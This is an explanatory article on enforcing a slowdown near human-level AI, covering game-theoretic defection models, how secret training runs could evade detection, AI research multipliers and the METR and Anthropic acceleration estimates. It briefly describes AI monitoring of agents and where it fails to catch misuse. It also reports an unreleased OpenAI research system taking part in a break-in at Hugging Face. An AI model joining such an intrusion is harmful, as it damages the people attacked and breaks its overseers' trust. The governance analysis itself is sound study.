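# Enforcing a slowdown near human-level AI: the incentive to defect and the proposals to counter it

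## What the slowdown is for, and what it means to defect from it

A slowdown near human-level AI is a proposal in AI governance. Developers would slow or pause their work on more capable systems once the best systems are about as capable as human experts. They would use those systems for safety research, and only then go on to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Much of the safety research concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their makers and users intend. The proposal is hard to enforce because a laboratory or country that carries on while the others hold back may gain a large advantage over them, and all of them know this in advance.

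### What the time is for

The most detailed version is Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. They first pause all new training runs, then resume them under joint rules that require every frontier company to share its algorithms with the others.

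*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes safety work done in stages. Engineers begin with control systems, in which separately trained AIs monitor one another while adversarial teams keep testing the defences. They then use interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and redesigned training to make honest, cooperative AIs at the level of top human experts, though they can't guarantee this behaviour in every situation. Vast numbers of these AIs, possibly thinking much faster than people, do alignment research and look for designs whose safety humans can understand or even prove. If they fail, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

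One reason to hold AI at human level, rather than stop sooner, is that alignment research may need advanced AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives two reasons why it might. Results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, so researchers need strong ones to study. Capable systems can also do research themselves, which was the idea behind OpenAI's plan for a human-level automated alignment researcher. Advocates of racing use both points to argue that slowing frontier development also slows safety work. But the same points can support a slowdown at human level, where developers would have systems strong enough to help with alignment and would stay at that level while using them for the research.

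The weakness is that people would have to rely on the AIs' research before anyone has solved the problem the research is about. A complete stop, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, avoids this. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the project's reasons for preferring Plan A. Plan S looks better to someone who expects a deal to last and doubts that somewhat stronger AI would help much with safety. The project guesses that even a well-run stop would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. So the choice between the two plans depends on how well anyone can enforce either.

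Another reason to hold at this point is that the next step could be very fast. On the default trajectory in *AI 2040*, only two months separate AI that outperforms top experts from superintelligence. *IIIc. Superalignment*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, allowed less than a year for a similar jump. These are projections, but if either is roughly right, governments would have very little time to decide anything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the problem by replaying the twentieth century ten times faster, which shortens the Cuban Missile Crisis to 31 hours.

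In the 2026 debate, a slowdown short of a halt is usually called pacing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Change can still be fast during a slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about Plan A, note that in its slowed-down world only 8 percent of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s.

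### Who would have to hold back, and how they might not

A slowdown would involve few parties. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They wrote that no lab could slow down alone. The companies' Chinese rivals include Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a road map to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The U.S. and Chinese governments can regulate the companies, buy from them or take them over.

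There are therefore two contests, one between laboratories and one between countries. Formal models tend to merge them. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), assumes that countries guide what their firms do. That is doubtful for the United States at present. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, points out that no American law explicitly prohibits a company from letting AI improve itself indefinitely.

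To defect is to continue advancing capabilities, openly or secretly, while others keep to the slowdown. The simplest form is an open restart, in which a company or government announces that it is resuming. This gains the defector little time, because everyone else can then resume too.

A secret training run is more dangerous. Under Plan A, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and during the pause the chips may run existing models but not train new ones. A defector would therefore need an undeclared data centre or a way to pass off training as ordinary use. Openly published model weights (the files that hold a trained model) would give such a project a head start, so the AI Futures Project advises against releasing them for the strongest systems.

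The third form of defection doesn't require a hidden facility, because a company can finish a model, keep it secret, and use it to develop its successor. Hammond suspects that new models will be private by default once development gets fast enough. This kind of defection is also hard to distinguish from permitted work, since the slowdown is meant to let AIs do research, and a finding about why a model fails can make the next one safer or only more capable. Abraham and colleagues add that a party can speed up even less noticeably by moving staff and computing power away from risk reduction.

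When the other side fails to answer a secret defection in time, the defection becomes a breakout.

### Four outcomes

Game theory can describe the temptation to defect as a game between two parties, A and B, each of which either holds back or races. The table gives A's payoff in each case. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | C, mutual restraint: 10 | S, restraint while the other races: 0 |
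| A races | T, defecting alone: 16 | R, mutual racing: 6 |

The order T > C > R > S makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 16 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 6 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 6, although each would have got 10 if both had held back.

The claim that C exceeds R is an assumption. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn more per round than two who both develop safely. Game theorists call this a deadlock, meaning there is no better joint outcome to enforce. Only the accumulated risk of losing everything changes this. Over the whole race, mutual safety yields 59 points, while mutual unsafe development yields 68 if the players avoid that loss, so mutual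 safety has the higher expected payoff once the chance of loss passes about 13 percent. Parties who think the risk is lower than that have no reason to want a slowdown.

The bigger dispute is whether T really exceeds C. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the advocates' payoffs, which are 4 for racing alone (T), 3 for mutual restraint (C), 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint while the other side races. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of catastrophic risks. They also lower racing alone to 3, because rivals can steal the model or sabotage the project, so a lead may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is indeed no longer strictly dominant, but the result is limited, because in their revised table racing still never does worse than restraint and does better whenever the other side races. Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint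 only when C is larger than T.

According to Abraham and colleagues, the game becomes a stag hunt, or coordination game, if the loss from catastrophe, which both countries bear if either one races, exceeds the extra gain a country can expect from racing alone. Each side then prefers to hold back if the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma. In the table, the extra gain from racing alone is 6. Subtracting a shared loss of 8 wherever either country races lowers T, the payoff for doing so alone, to 8, below the 10 for mutual restraint.

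*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, argues that the risk of doom needed to turn the race into a stag hunt depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of it is enough, and if the two are equal in size, it takes 50 percent. One commenter replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning very highly. The essay also finds that how bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, because it assumes that nobody builds superintelligence under mutual restraint. But a slowdown at human level is supposed to end, and somebody may still come second when it does, so the fear of losing matters again.

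The incentive to defect is strongest for whoever is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. The results below assume that the winner takes everything and that there is moderate uncertainty about who can build superintelligence (0.2 on the paper's scale). If the two sides are equal, the paper's formulas imply that mutual restraint is stable when each side thinks catastrophe is at least 0.76 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the leader instead has an 88 percent chance of winning when both hold back, it is content to pause, but the laggard holds back only if it thinks catastrophe is more than twice as bad as a safe win is good. The paper is a preprint and its model treats the race as a single decision, so the asymmetry matters more than the exact figures.

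It is also unclear whether governments rate the danger this highly. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising, citing polls, the international AI safety summits and the safety institutes that followed. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to a later American action plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Geoffrey Irving, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the situation is already dangerous enough that a laboratory would be rational to stop on its own. Hammond describes the laboratories as feeling locked into a prisoner's dilemma, though both accounts may be true of different people.

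Even a stag hunt needs some enforcement, because a party with no wish to cheat may still race if it suspects that its rival is cheating. With the shared cost still at 8, the payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 8 for racing alone, −2 for mutual racing and −8 for restraint while the other races. A party then does better to race if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that its rival is secretly racing.

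### How likely detection has to be

The harder case is the one where T exceeds C, and a slowdown that can survive it should survive the easier one too. Suppose others may catch a defector in time to answer. Write P for what the defector ends up with if they do, and q for the chance that they do. Defecting is then worth P with chance q and T otherwise, an average of qP + (1 − q)T. Complying pays at least as well when C is no smaller than this average, which works out as

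q ≥ (T − C) / (T − P).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. With C = 10, T = 16 and P = 4, it is 6 divided by 12, or 50 percent. If the chance of a timely response is below 50 percent, self-interest alone will not sustain the slowdown. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

"In time" matters a great deal in this formula. If inspectors would notice 80 percent of secret projects, and governments would respond before it was too late in 60 percent of those cases, q is only 48 percent and the defector goes ahead. The penalty also has to be severe. If P is as high as C, the threshold reaches 100 percent, and anything short of certain detection fails to deter.

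The threat of future retaliation holds many ordinary agreements together, but it is a weak way to enforce a slowdown near human-level AI. Abraham and colleagues note that repeated dealings can sustain restraint if each side threatens to race permanently after a breach. But artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks, arrives only once and ends the game in their model. How much the prize of AGI counts relative to the ordinary returns from AI along the way depends on the odds that AGI arrives in the current round. If the chance rises from 10 to 50 percent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so the prize counts nine times as much, and it is also more likely that there will be no later round in which to punish a defector.

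Each kind of enforcement changes a different part of the calculation. Merging laboratories, or replacing rival national programmes with a joint one, reduces the number of parties that must each find compliance worthwhile. If each party independently has a 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 53 percent with six parties and 81 percent with two. Roussel and colleagues also expect extra players to make restraint harder, though they have not modelled this.

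A lawful agreement among competitors mostly raises C, because complying no longer carries the risk of an antitrust case. Raising C from 10 to 12 lowers the threshold to 33 percent. The agreement can also let the companies write audits and penalties into a contract, which improves q and lowers P.

Better detection raises the actual chance of a timely response without changing the threshold. It also reassures a party that would race only because it suspects others of racing, so it is useful in either game.

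The remaining option is to lower P. Reducing it from 4 to −8 cuts the threshold from 50 percent to 25 percent. Plan A tries to do this by placing each side's new data centres within the other's reach, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that a side about to have its chips seized would destroy them first. Threats to sabotage a defector's project also lower P, provided the defector believes the other side would carry them out.

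## Why defecting pays more once AI does AI research

The payoff from defecting alone, T in the earlier example, depends on how far a defector can get before anyone stops it. A defector can get further when AI systems help design, code and test their successors. The research multiplier measures this effect as the number of times faster research goes with AI doing part of the work than with people alone.

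### What a few months of secret work buy

In a hypothetical race, the leader has paused, but a follower secretly keeps going. The follower is six months behind, measured at the ordinary pace of progress.

| Research multiplier | Time to draw level | Follower's position after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 3 months behind |
| 2 | 3 months | level |
| 3 | 2 months | 3 months ahead |
| 10 | about 18 days | 24 months ahead |

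If the leader needs three months to notice the work and respond, it responds in time at a multiplier of 1 but too late at any multiplier above 2. The leader can then end its own pause and use its own research AIs. But if both sides have a multiplier of 10, the leader would need more than two months to reach the level the defector had reached when the response began. By then the defector would have made more progress, perhaps with faster systems.

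The table keeps the multiplier constant, which may understate the problem. Suppose it starts at 2 and doubles to 4 once the follower has closed half the gap, because the follower is now using its improved model. The first half then takes a month and a half and the second about three weeks, so the follower catches up in two and a quarter months instead of three.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to expect growth of this kind. It estimated in March 2025 that the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5 times a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together these trends would multiply AI research labour by 25 each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. Once AI and human research labour are of similar size, the total grows at nearly the AI rate. But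 these are worldwide figures, and a hidden project would have only a small share of the chips.

### Leads that widen

A follower in a technology race can usually gain ground by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff and studying its products. A leader that does its research with unreleased models gives followers less to copy, and each new model helps it build the next. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and does research at three times the normal speed, while its follower has weaker models and works at twice the normal speed. After a year, the lead will have grown to fifteen months of normal-speed progress.

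Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already works partly this way. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, its recent speed-up came from internal models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Rivals can't buy access to them or train on their output.

But secrecy protects this kind of lead only until the methods get out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the company's decision to withhold the causes of the speed-up. He said the information was commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap. If he is right about the roadmap, other developers could use the same methods once they knew them, so theft or a leak by an employee could narrow the lead. Plan A's rule that frontier companies share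 their algorithms would narrow it by design.

### Less for outsiders to notice

A secret project is also easier to hide when it needs fewer people. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. Exposure is almost certain with 1,000 people, but the chance falls to 63 percent with 100 and 18 percent with 20.

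AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, would do most of the remaining work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and a separate system passes about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Anthropic built this monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour by agents, not by managers who tell the agents to break an agreement. To catch those managers, an outside inspector would need access to the logs and some way to tell safety research from capabilities research.

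Automation doesn't remove the need for chips and electricity. So as projects employ fewer people, inspectors have to rely more on watching the hardware.

### A bigger prize and less time to answer

Faster research also raises the value of a lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a sped-up twentieth century in which the first atomic bomb test comes only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. At that pace, a country a few months ahead could have weapons that its rivals had barely begun to study. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about whether a lead brings domination still apply.

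Governments wouldn't speed up at the same rate. In the same thought experiment, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would have been far riskier. AI advisers might help officials analyse a suspected breach, but the officials would still have to agree on what it meant and what to do.

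In the earlier example, with C = 10, T = 16 and P = 4, the deterrence threshold was 50 percent. If faster research raises T to 28 and nothing else changes, the threshold becomes

(28 − 10) / (28 − 4) = 75 percent.

The actual chance of a timely response falls as well. If the shorter response window halves the share of detected projects that governments answer in time, the chance drops from 48 percent to 24. It was just below the old threshold of 50 percent, but would be far below the new one of 75 percent. The other side would have to lower P from 4 to −8 to bring the threshold back to 50 percent by punishment alone.

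### How large the multiplier is now

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. As Mint reports, Claude led 26 percent of the measured work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

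Anthropic compiled the index from its own work records, including Slack messages. The company concedes that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The index also measures a share of work, not the speed of research. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude may also speed up tasks it collaborates on but doesn't lead. A rising index is therefore consistent with many different research speedups.

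METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring speed. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. Their main findings appear at length in a post by thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests largely on a composite of benchmark scores, which had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not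 cause the speedup.

A research multiplier compares AI-assisted research with research by people alone, so a comparison with last year doesn't quite measure it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes around 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the additional AI help makes research about 1.8 times as fast. The full multiplier is probably a little higher, because researchers already had some help from AI last year.

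At a multiplier of 1.8, the follower in the table catches up in 3.3 months, slightly too late to beat a three-month response. At 1.3 it takes 4.6 months, and at 3 it takes two months. So within METR's range, a three-month response could be comfortably fast enough or too slow.

The estimate may be too high. Infobae reports two reasons that METR itself gives: the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the benchmark result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR runs the analysis, and is 1.4 when it includes all developers' models. METR suggests that the gap between Anthropic's result and the result for all developers could exist because the benchmarks understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because its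 rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks, rather than because Anthropic is pulling away from them.

Anthropic's own published estimates have been somewhat lower than METR's. Thezvi reports a multiplier of "at least" 1.5 from the system card (the safety document released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. Infobae reports 1.7 from the card for Haiku 5.5, and explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary mentions OpenAI's September update on automating its research. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI's claim of strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but that is a target and includes no multiplier.

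For a slowdown, the gap between what a company publishes and what it knows may matter as much as the estimated speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said the speed-up had "not yet" reached a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

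METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A rival relying on the public report would have had little reason to suspect this. Even now, outsiders can check only part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

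### Scarce chips and diminishing returns

The multiplier may not grow much further, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and adding researchers without adding chips leaves them waiting. A hidden project would be especially short of chips. Suppose the shortage slows it to a third of the ordinary pace. A multiplier of 3 would then only restore the ordinary pace, so the project would need the full six months to catch up, and a three-month response would come in time. To catch up within three months, it would need a multiplier of 6.

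Better algorithms can partly replace chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed to train a model of given performance falls about threefold each year, and AI could find such savings faster. METR saw no evidence that limits on training compute, chips for experiments, data or algorithms would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic has far more chips than a hidden project could have, so we can infer little from the finding about what a defector could do.

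People can also be a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times faster and the rest stays the same speed, the work as a whole gets done 1 / (1 − f + f/k) times as fast.

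This rule may help explain why Anthropic's models are, by METR's estimate, improving only about twice as fast as before, even though employees using the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If AI sped up 55 percent of the work twelvefold, the overall multiplier would be about 2. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, so this is only an illustration. The rule also implies that removing the last bottlenecks brings the largest gains. Raising the share of work that is sped up from 55 to 90 percent raises the multiplier from 2 to 5.7, and at 100 percent it reaches 12.

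Diminishing returns are a separate problem, because the easiest improvements come first and later ones take more research. METR writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising for this reason, and because progress has depended on scaling up compute. Other inputs to research would have to grow remarkably to compensate, and AI labour may be growing that fast. If the pace of research rises only with the square root of labour, a 25-fold increase in labour still makes research five times as fast. The real exponent could be lower than one half, and if it is low enough the acceleration fades.

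Physical limits are further off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before running into power and other constraints, and that algorithmic efficiency might improve a further 1,000-fold. Together, these gains would average about fivefold a year over a decade, compared with more than tenfold a year at the time of writing. Even at that slower rate, AI could progress a great deal during the few years a pause would have to hold.

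Recent forecasts have also been too low. Thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### Does the incentive peak?

Some would say that the incentive to defect peaks when AI begins to automate AI research. This requires the payoff from defecting to be lower both before and after that point.

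The claim about the earlier period is fairly safe. At a multiplier of 1, the follower in the table is still three months behind when the response comes, so there is less to gain from defecting and more time to react. The claim about the later period has much less support. METR sees a significant risk of still faster acceleration, and Amdahl's law implies that the final stages of automation add more speed than the early ones. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's index to nearly full automation by the end of 2027, which also suggests a continued rise, though the projection is based on a few months of data. The evidence supports an incentive to defect that starts rising with automation, and if there is a peak, it probably comes later.

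The payoff from defecting could eventually fall if the race is already decided. Suppose the leader detects a follower's secret project within a month and resumes work at a multiplier of 10, while the follower works at 3. The follower has made up three months of its six-month deficit, but it then falls seven months further behind every month, so it has little reason to start. The leader, however, could defect without much fear that anyone would catch up. A decided race may therefore move the temptation from the follower to the leader, which makes an agreement no safer.

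In Roussel and colleagues' model, the pressure on both sides to race peaks when they are nearly level, rather than at a particular date.

The payoff from defecting could also fall because the defector shares the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose losing control of superintelligence would be worth −32 to everyone, including whoever built it. If defecting alone is otherwise worth 16 and restraint is worth 10, defecting has the higher expected payoff only while the chance of catastrophe is below 12.5 percent. If defecting alone is otherwise worth 28, that threshold rises to 30 percent. A larger prize can therefore offset more risk, but not an unlimited amount.

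This is the basis of Roussel and colleagues' argument that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. The state doesn't have to care about the rest of the world, so long as it thinks that racing puts its own future at sufficient risk. Their model can also show what faster research would change. Count a safe win as 1, and let K be the cost of a catastrophe on that scale. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, w how much worse it is to lose safely than to win, L the chance of losing when both sides hold back, and b the advantage in speed that comes from racing against a paused rival. Holding back is then the better reply to a rival that holds back when

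K ≥ (w/r) × (1 − e^(−b)) × L − 1.

The earlier threshold of 0.76 for two equal sides comes from setting r = 0.15, w = 1 and b = 0.75 in this formula. If the loser shares some of the benefits, so that losing is only 70 percent as bad, the threshold falls to 0.23.

The paper derives b from the level of risk and uncertainty and doesn't model automated research, but one can enter a larger b in its formula. Tripling b to 2.25 raises the threshold from 0.76 to about 2. The threshold never passes 2.33, however large b becomes, because a racer can't do better than win for certain. If faster research also doubles the risk of catastrophe to 30 percent, the threshold stays below 0.67 whatever the advantage in speed, and a mutual pause would be easier to sustain than before AI did any research.

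The fear of being left behind behaves differently. A state that expects its rival to race will hold back only if

K ≥ ((1 − r)w/r) × (e^b − 1) × L − 1.

With the original figures, this requires K to be at least 2.2. If b triples, K must be at least 23, and the required value has no upper limit. Doubling the risk to 30 percent still leaves it at about 9. Between the two thresholds, each side holds back only if it is confident that the other is doing so, and faster research greatly widens that range. So automated research may only moderately increase the temptation to cheat a compliant rival, while greatly increasing the fear that the rival is cheating. Inspections that reassure both sides would then become more valuable.

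By the same formula, the temptation to defect may grow as a slowdown succeeds, because making AI safer lowers r. Cutting the risk from 15 to 5 percent, with b back at 0.75, raises the threshold for mutual restraint from 0.76 to about 4.3, because the defector has less to fear from its own project. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a version of their model with many steps, pausing would make sense only until the gain from more safety work fell below the gain from getting ahead. On that view, an agreement would be most fragile near its end, when most of the safety work is done and the AIs available to a defector are most capable.

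## Can rival laboratories slow down with nobody to enforce it?

Companies may hold back without a regulator or contract if each expects to lose more from a disaster than it would gain by getting ahead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), shows when this can happen between two AI developers that care only about profit.

### A race with a shared disaster

Each firm in their model picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety is a separate threshold that represents the state of alignment research and of society's preparations. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a racing firm's progress, and neither firm can make it rise faster.

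There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate of disaster, may be constant above the threshold or grow with the distance from it. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard at once, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up with them.

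Until a disaster occurs, a firm earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together, but either firm earns even more if it advances alone.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms go at full speed forever. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level advance exactly as fast as the safety threshold and run no risk. If one firm is ahead, its rival races to catch up, and the leader waits if waiting benefits it. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm can do better by changing its behaviour while the other keeps to the pattern.

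The effective hazard determines which patterns are equilibria. It is the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. The last column of the table uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing both possible | 0.5 to 1 |
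| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that the two firms give up by pacing together instead of racing. If the hazard is smaller than that, both are better off racing. The upper cutoff is the profit growth that one firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is larger than that, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. If Geoffrey Irving is right that it would now be rational for a laboratory to stop on its own, the real world belongs in the bottom row.

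In one of the paper's worked examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. Relative to a firm's current rate of profit, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 and permanent racing 0.345, so both firms prefer pacing. But racing is also an equilibrium. If its rival always races, a firm with a small lead gets 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival draws level, so it races. The two firms can therefore end up racing even though both would prefer to pace.

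In this example, any effective hazard above 0.5 makes both firms prefer joint pacing to a joint race, and also makes pacing an equilibrium. The two conditions coincide only because each firm sees the other's progress immediately. If one firm speeds up, the other matches it at once, so the first gains no lead and both end up racing.

### What makes pacing easier or harder

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, they fall to 0.4 and 0.8, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience does too if the hazard grows with distance, because the worst danger then comes late in the race. But if the hazard grows slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

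The firms' starting point also matters. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally capable firms that are already above the threshold will stop and wait only if safety would catch up within about 0.12 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. If the wait is longer, both do better by racing. The security failures of 2026 suggest that the leading companies may already be above the threshold, and if they are far above it, they have little reason to stop under this model.

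Whether automated AI research makes restraint harder depends on how quickly the danger grows with capability, which nobody knows. Suppose automation doubles the firms' top speed while safety advances as before. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the lower cutoff rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and racing is the only option left. If the hazard grows with distance, as in the worked example, a faster race also reaches dangerous capabilities sooner. The value of racing then falls from 0.345 to about 0.32, and pacing remains possible.

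Fudenberg and Koh also find that two firms can often sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, so long as both prefer pacing to racing. This is more encouraging than Abraham and colleagues' result that retaliation works poorly when AGI arrives once and ends the game. The results differ because, in Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, profits grow without end and the race has no finish line. The threat would lose much of its force if one firm could win the race before its rival responded.

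### Progress that rivals can't see

Companies usually finish a model some time before they release it. To capture this, the paper adds a fixed lag, L, before a firm's progress becomes visible. A firm that races in secret now gets a head start before its rival finds out. In the example, with the hazard constant at 0.9, racing in secret is worth about

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

At a lag of 0.3, defecting yields 0.38, less than the 0.40 from pacing. At a lag of 1 it yields 0.41, so each firm would defect. Pacing is an equilibrium only for lags up to about 0.61. Both firms prefer joint pacing to a joint race at every lag, but at longer lags than this neither can trust the other to keep pacing. Pacing is an equilibrium at every lag only if the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff.

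Faster research makes the lag more dangerous. In the example, a laboratory that races in secret gains 0.5 units of capability on a pacing rival in each unit of time. If its top speed doubles, it gains 1.5 units.

This version of the model probably exaggerates the temptation to defect because it assumes that a system creates danger only after its release. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI research system took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A firm that races in secret may therefore run the risk well before it earns anything.

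The lags before release are long by industry standards. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so. He also estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a company's private model may be as far ahead of its public one as the company is ahead of its rivals.

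Withholding a dangerous model protects the public but makes it harder for rivals to judge how far the company has got. Anthropic reduced this problem by describing Mythos in April, two months before its planned release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a laboratory.

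### What the companies promised and paused in 2026

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, committed the company to pause whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic weakened that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the original promise in an August letter that thezvi reproduces, together with promises that OpenAI and Meta made in 2025 to stop development if a critical risk appeared and they lacked the safeguards for it.

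A promise of this kind can leave the leader worse off. In the worked example, a leader that slows until its rival draws level and then races again gets 0.340, slightly less than it would get by racing all along. Pausing helps the leader only if the rival also slows once it has caught up, and Anthropic's policy can't make the rival do that. The old promise avoided this problem because it applied whatever rivals did, but keeping it would have meant falling behind if they had raced on.

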